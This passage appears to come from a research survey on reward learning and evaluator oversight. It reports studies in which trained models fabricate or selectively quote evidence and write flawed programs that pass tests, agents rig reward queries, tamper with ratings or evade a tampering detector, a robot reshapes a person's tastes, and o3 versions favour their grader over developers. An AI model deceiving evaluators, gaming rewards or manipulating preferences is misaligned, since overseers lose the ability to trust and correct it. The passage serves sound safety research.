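| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Training barely made the models' answers more correct. In the first row, it lowered the evaluators' accuracy from slightly above 50% to below 50%. Kong and Yang's theorem requires an expert who is right more than half the time on every question, and after training these evaluators did not meet that threshold even on average.

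The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote partly wrong programs that were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity, but their method did no better than chance. The same method had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

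The evaluators had only three minutes, too little time to carefully read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, while the correct answers came from people without a time limit. The results therefore apply to hurried evaluators and don't show that people cannot judge these answers. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might mislead evaluators more or less often.

### Can experts judge safety research?

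Extra time doesn't help much when nobody can check the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, it matched 49% of the time over all levels of confidence, so discussion did not raise agreement in general. When the researcher reported strong confidence, it matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues got more reliable labels mainly by selecting these confident judgements, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

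If researchers make mistakes independently, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means about 80%. But there was no independent record of which proposals would have led to good research.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 166 pairs. They then limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of these. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the estimate is 83%.

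A language model could answer such queries far more cheaply, but the best one tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels only 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten percentage points. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

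Reading and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes in total. A commenter on the *TASTE* LessWrong forum post doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion, and suspected that the models also had too few resources.

In a different project, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic avoid subjective judgements by giving automated researchers only problems where a benchmark can be used to test whether a fix works. This depends on the benchmark still measuring the right thing after the automated researchers have optimised against it many times.

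### Gaining by choosing whom to ask

An agent that learns its reward while trying to maximise it may choose questions that will get the answers it wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. The reward is 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother. It would still ask her if doing so reduced its reward by 1, since 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would then give a higher reward for either career.

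Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it learns on average. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward and the answers only reveal those facts. For example, if a child's parents always agreed but the child didn't know what they thought, asking either parent would only reveal their shared answer.

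Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it does this, it has a 50% chance of learning that white should win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

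An agent may also avoid asking. In a small grid version of the career example, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked, its reward was the average of the two careers' rewards, so it went for the banker's money without asking. It earned 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the parents' standard.

Most methods in the earlier sections treat the reward as a fixed fact and each answer as evidence about it. These methods are uninfluenceable if their model of the expert is right. A child who knew that the mother says "banker" to everyone would learn nothing from her answer, and so would gain nothing by asking her. The incentive to influence answers appears when the agent takes at face value an answer it helped bring about.

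Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what the expert would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and earned an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard. The agent with this counterfactual reward asked the mother and earned 5.0.

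With this remedy, the designer must choose the right default and precisely define terms such as "asking" and "parent", and the agent must be able to work out what the expert would have said. The remedy also makes later corrections difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

### Corrupted rewards

An agent can also interfere with the expert's answer before receiving it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers it can get the highest possible reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. They distinguish the true reward of each state from the observed reward, which an unknown function may have corrupted.

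If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every world. For every world with true rewards R between 0 and 1, there is another with true rewards 1 − R and a different corruption, in which the agent observes exactly the same rewards and so behaves identically. If it earns a true total of 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. In the robot example, the robot cannot tell whether the shower or baking cakes is the corrupted state.

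An agent can do badly even when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues constructed problems in which at most two of ten risky states give false rewards, and the agent can reach every state and stay there. Even an agent that allows for corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can lose 0.9 per step in these problems, out of a maximum of 1. The state that looks best may be corrupted, and the agent receives evidence about a state's reward only while it is in that state.

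Reward queries can avoid this, because an agent standing in the kitchen can ask about the shower. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn every true reward if at most q states corrupt the answers and it can ask about each state from more than 2q different states. With two corrupting states, asking from five is enough, because at least three of the five answers are correct. Asking from one state that the designer knows to be safe is also enough. Both results assume that answers given in non-corrupting states are always right, so they address faulty sensors but not an expert who misjudges the shower wherever the agent asks.

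### Judging a different action from the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks the expert to rate the other, then learns only from that rating.

Suppose the expert rates working at 1 and pressing a certain button at −1, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating received.

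| Action the expert rates | Rating received if the agent works | Rating received if it presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button | −1 | 9 |

An ordinary agent receives ratings only of the action it takes, so it compares 1 for working with 9 for pressing the button, and learns to press it. With decoupled approval, working is rated 2 higher whichever action the agent takes, so the agent learns to work. The 10 points that pressing the button adds to each rating still act as noise. If the agent presses the button half the time, the ratings of each action lie 5 above or below their average, so the agent needs more answers to detect the difference of 2.

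Uesato and colleagues proved that tampering does not change the average update if it adds the same amount to every action's rating. The guarantee fails if tampering affects some ratings more than others, for example if the agent persuades the expert that pressing the button is good. The method also assumes that the expert can foresee the long-term consequences of each action, because the agent maximises only the next rating.

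They tested this in a three-dimensional game where the agent collects apples. The game stores feedback for the agent as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move.

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient, rating the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
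| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but the new agent learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time. Much of the improvement came from maximising only the next rating, because the agent no longer gained from creating future chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further, from 18% to 6%, and from 26% to 12% in an equivalent pair of Q-learning agents.

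In the experiment, a simulated expert rated an action at each of about 100 million environment steps, more than any person could rate. Uesato and colleagues did not test whether decoupling still works when a reward model supplies most of the ratings.

### Preferences that the agent changes

Besides tampering, which falsifies the expert's answers without changing their preferences, an agent might change what the expert wants, so that the answers are still sincere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this by including the person's current reward function in the problem formulation. The same event can then have different rewards before and after the person changes, and the agent's actions can cause that change.

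Suppose the person in the food example rates the apple 5 and the corn 3. The corn is easier to fetch, so the robot serves it for a month and praises it constantly, until the person sincerely rates it 9. Each serving of corn instead of an apple lost 2 points by the old ratings but gained 4 by the new ones. With more answers, the robot could estimate both sets of ratings more accurately, but the answers wouldn't show which set it should use. If it uses the new ratings, it can earn reward by changing people's tastes, but if it always uses the old ones, it ignores changes that the person made for good reasons.

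The paper compares eight definitions of what the agent should aim for. Some may fail to prevent undesirable influence, and the others make the agent too cautious to be practical. Decoupled approval does not solve this problem either, because its guarantee covers only changes that raise all ratings equally, but the robot has raised only the rating of corn.

### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn that its reward depends on a grader, the automatic expert that scores its outputs, and aim for high scores instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both aims produce the same behaviour, so more answers from that grader cannot distinguish them.

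Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the second's these preferences were reversed. If the model follows its grader, the first copy should favour completing the task and the second should favour honesty, against the leadership's preference in each case.

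The documents had to describe the grader and another party as having conflicting preferences. When they described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that others shared it, so a model trying to please users might also have followed the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

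They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
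| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, so the large difference arose because it became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The same trend appeared in harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or the leadership, although the strength of the trend varied. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so training seems to have increased sensitivity to the grader in particular. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average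 of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

These results come mainly from programming tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how often released models behave this way. The method measures the problem but does not correct it. It also assumes that the documents change only the model's beliefs about who wants what. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but could not rule out that some other difference favoured one side.
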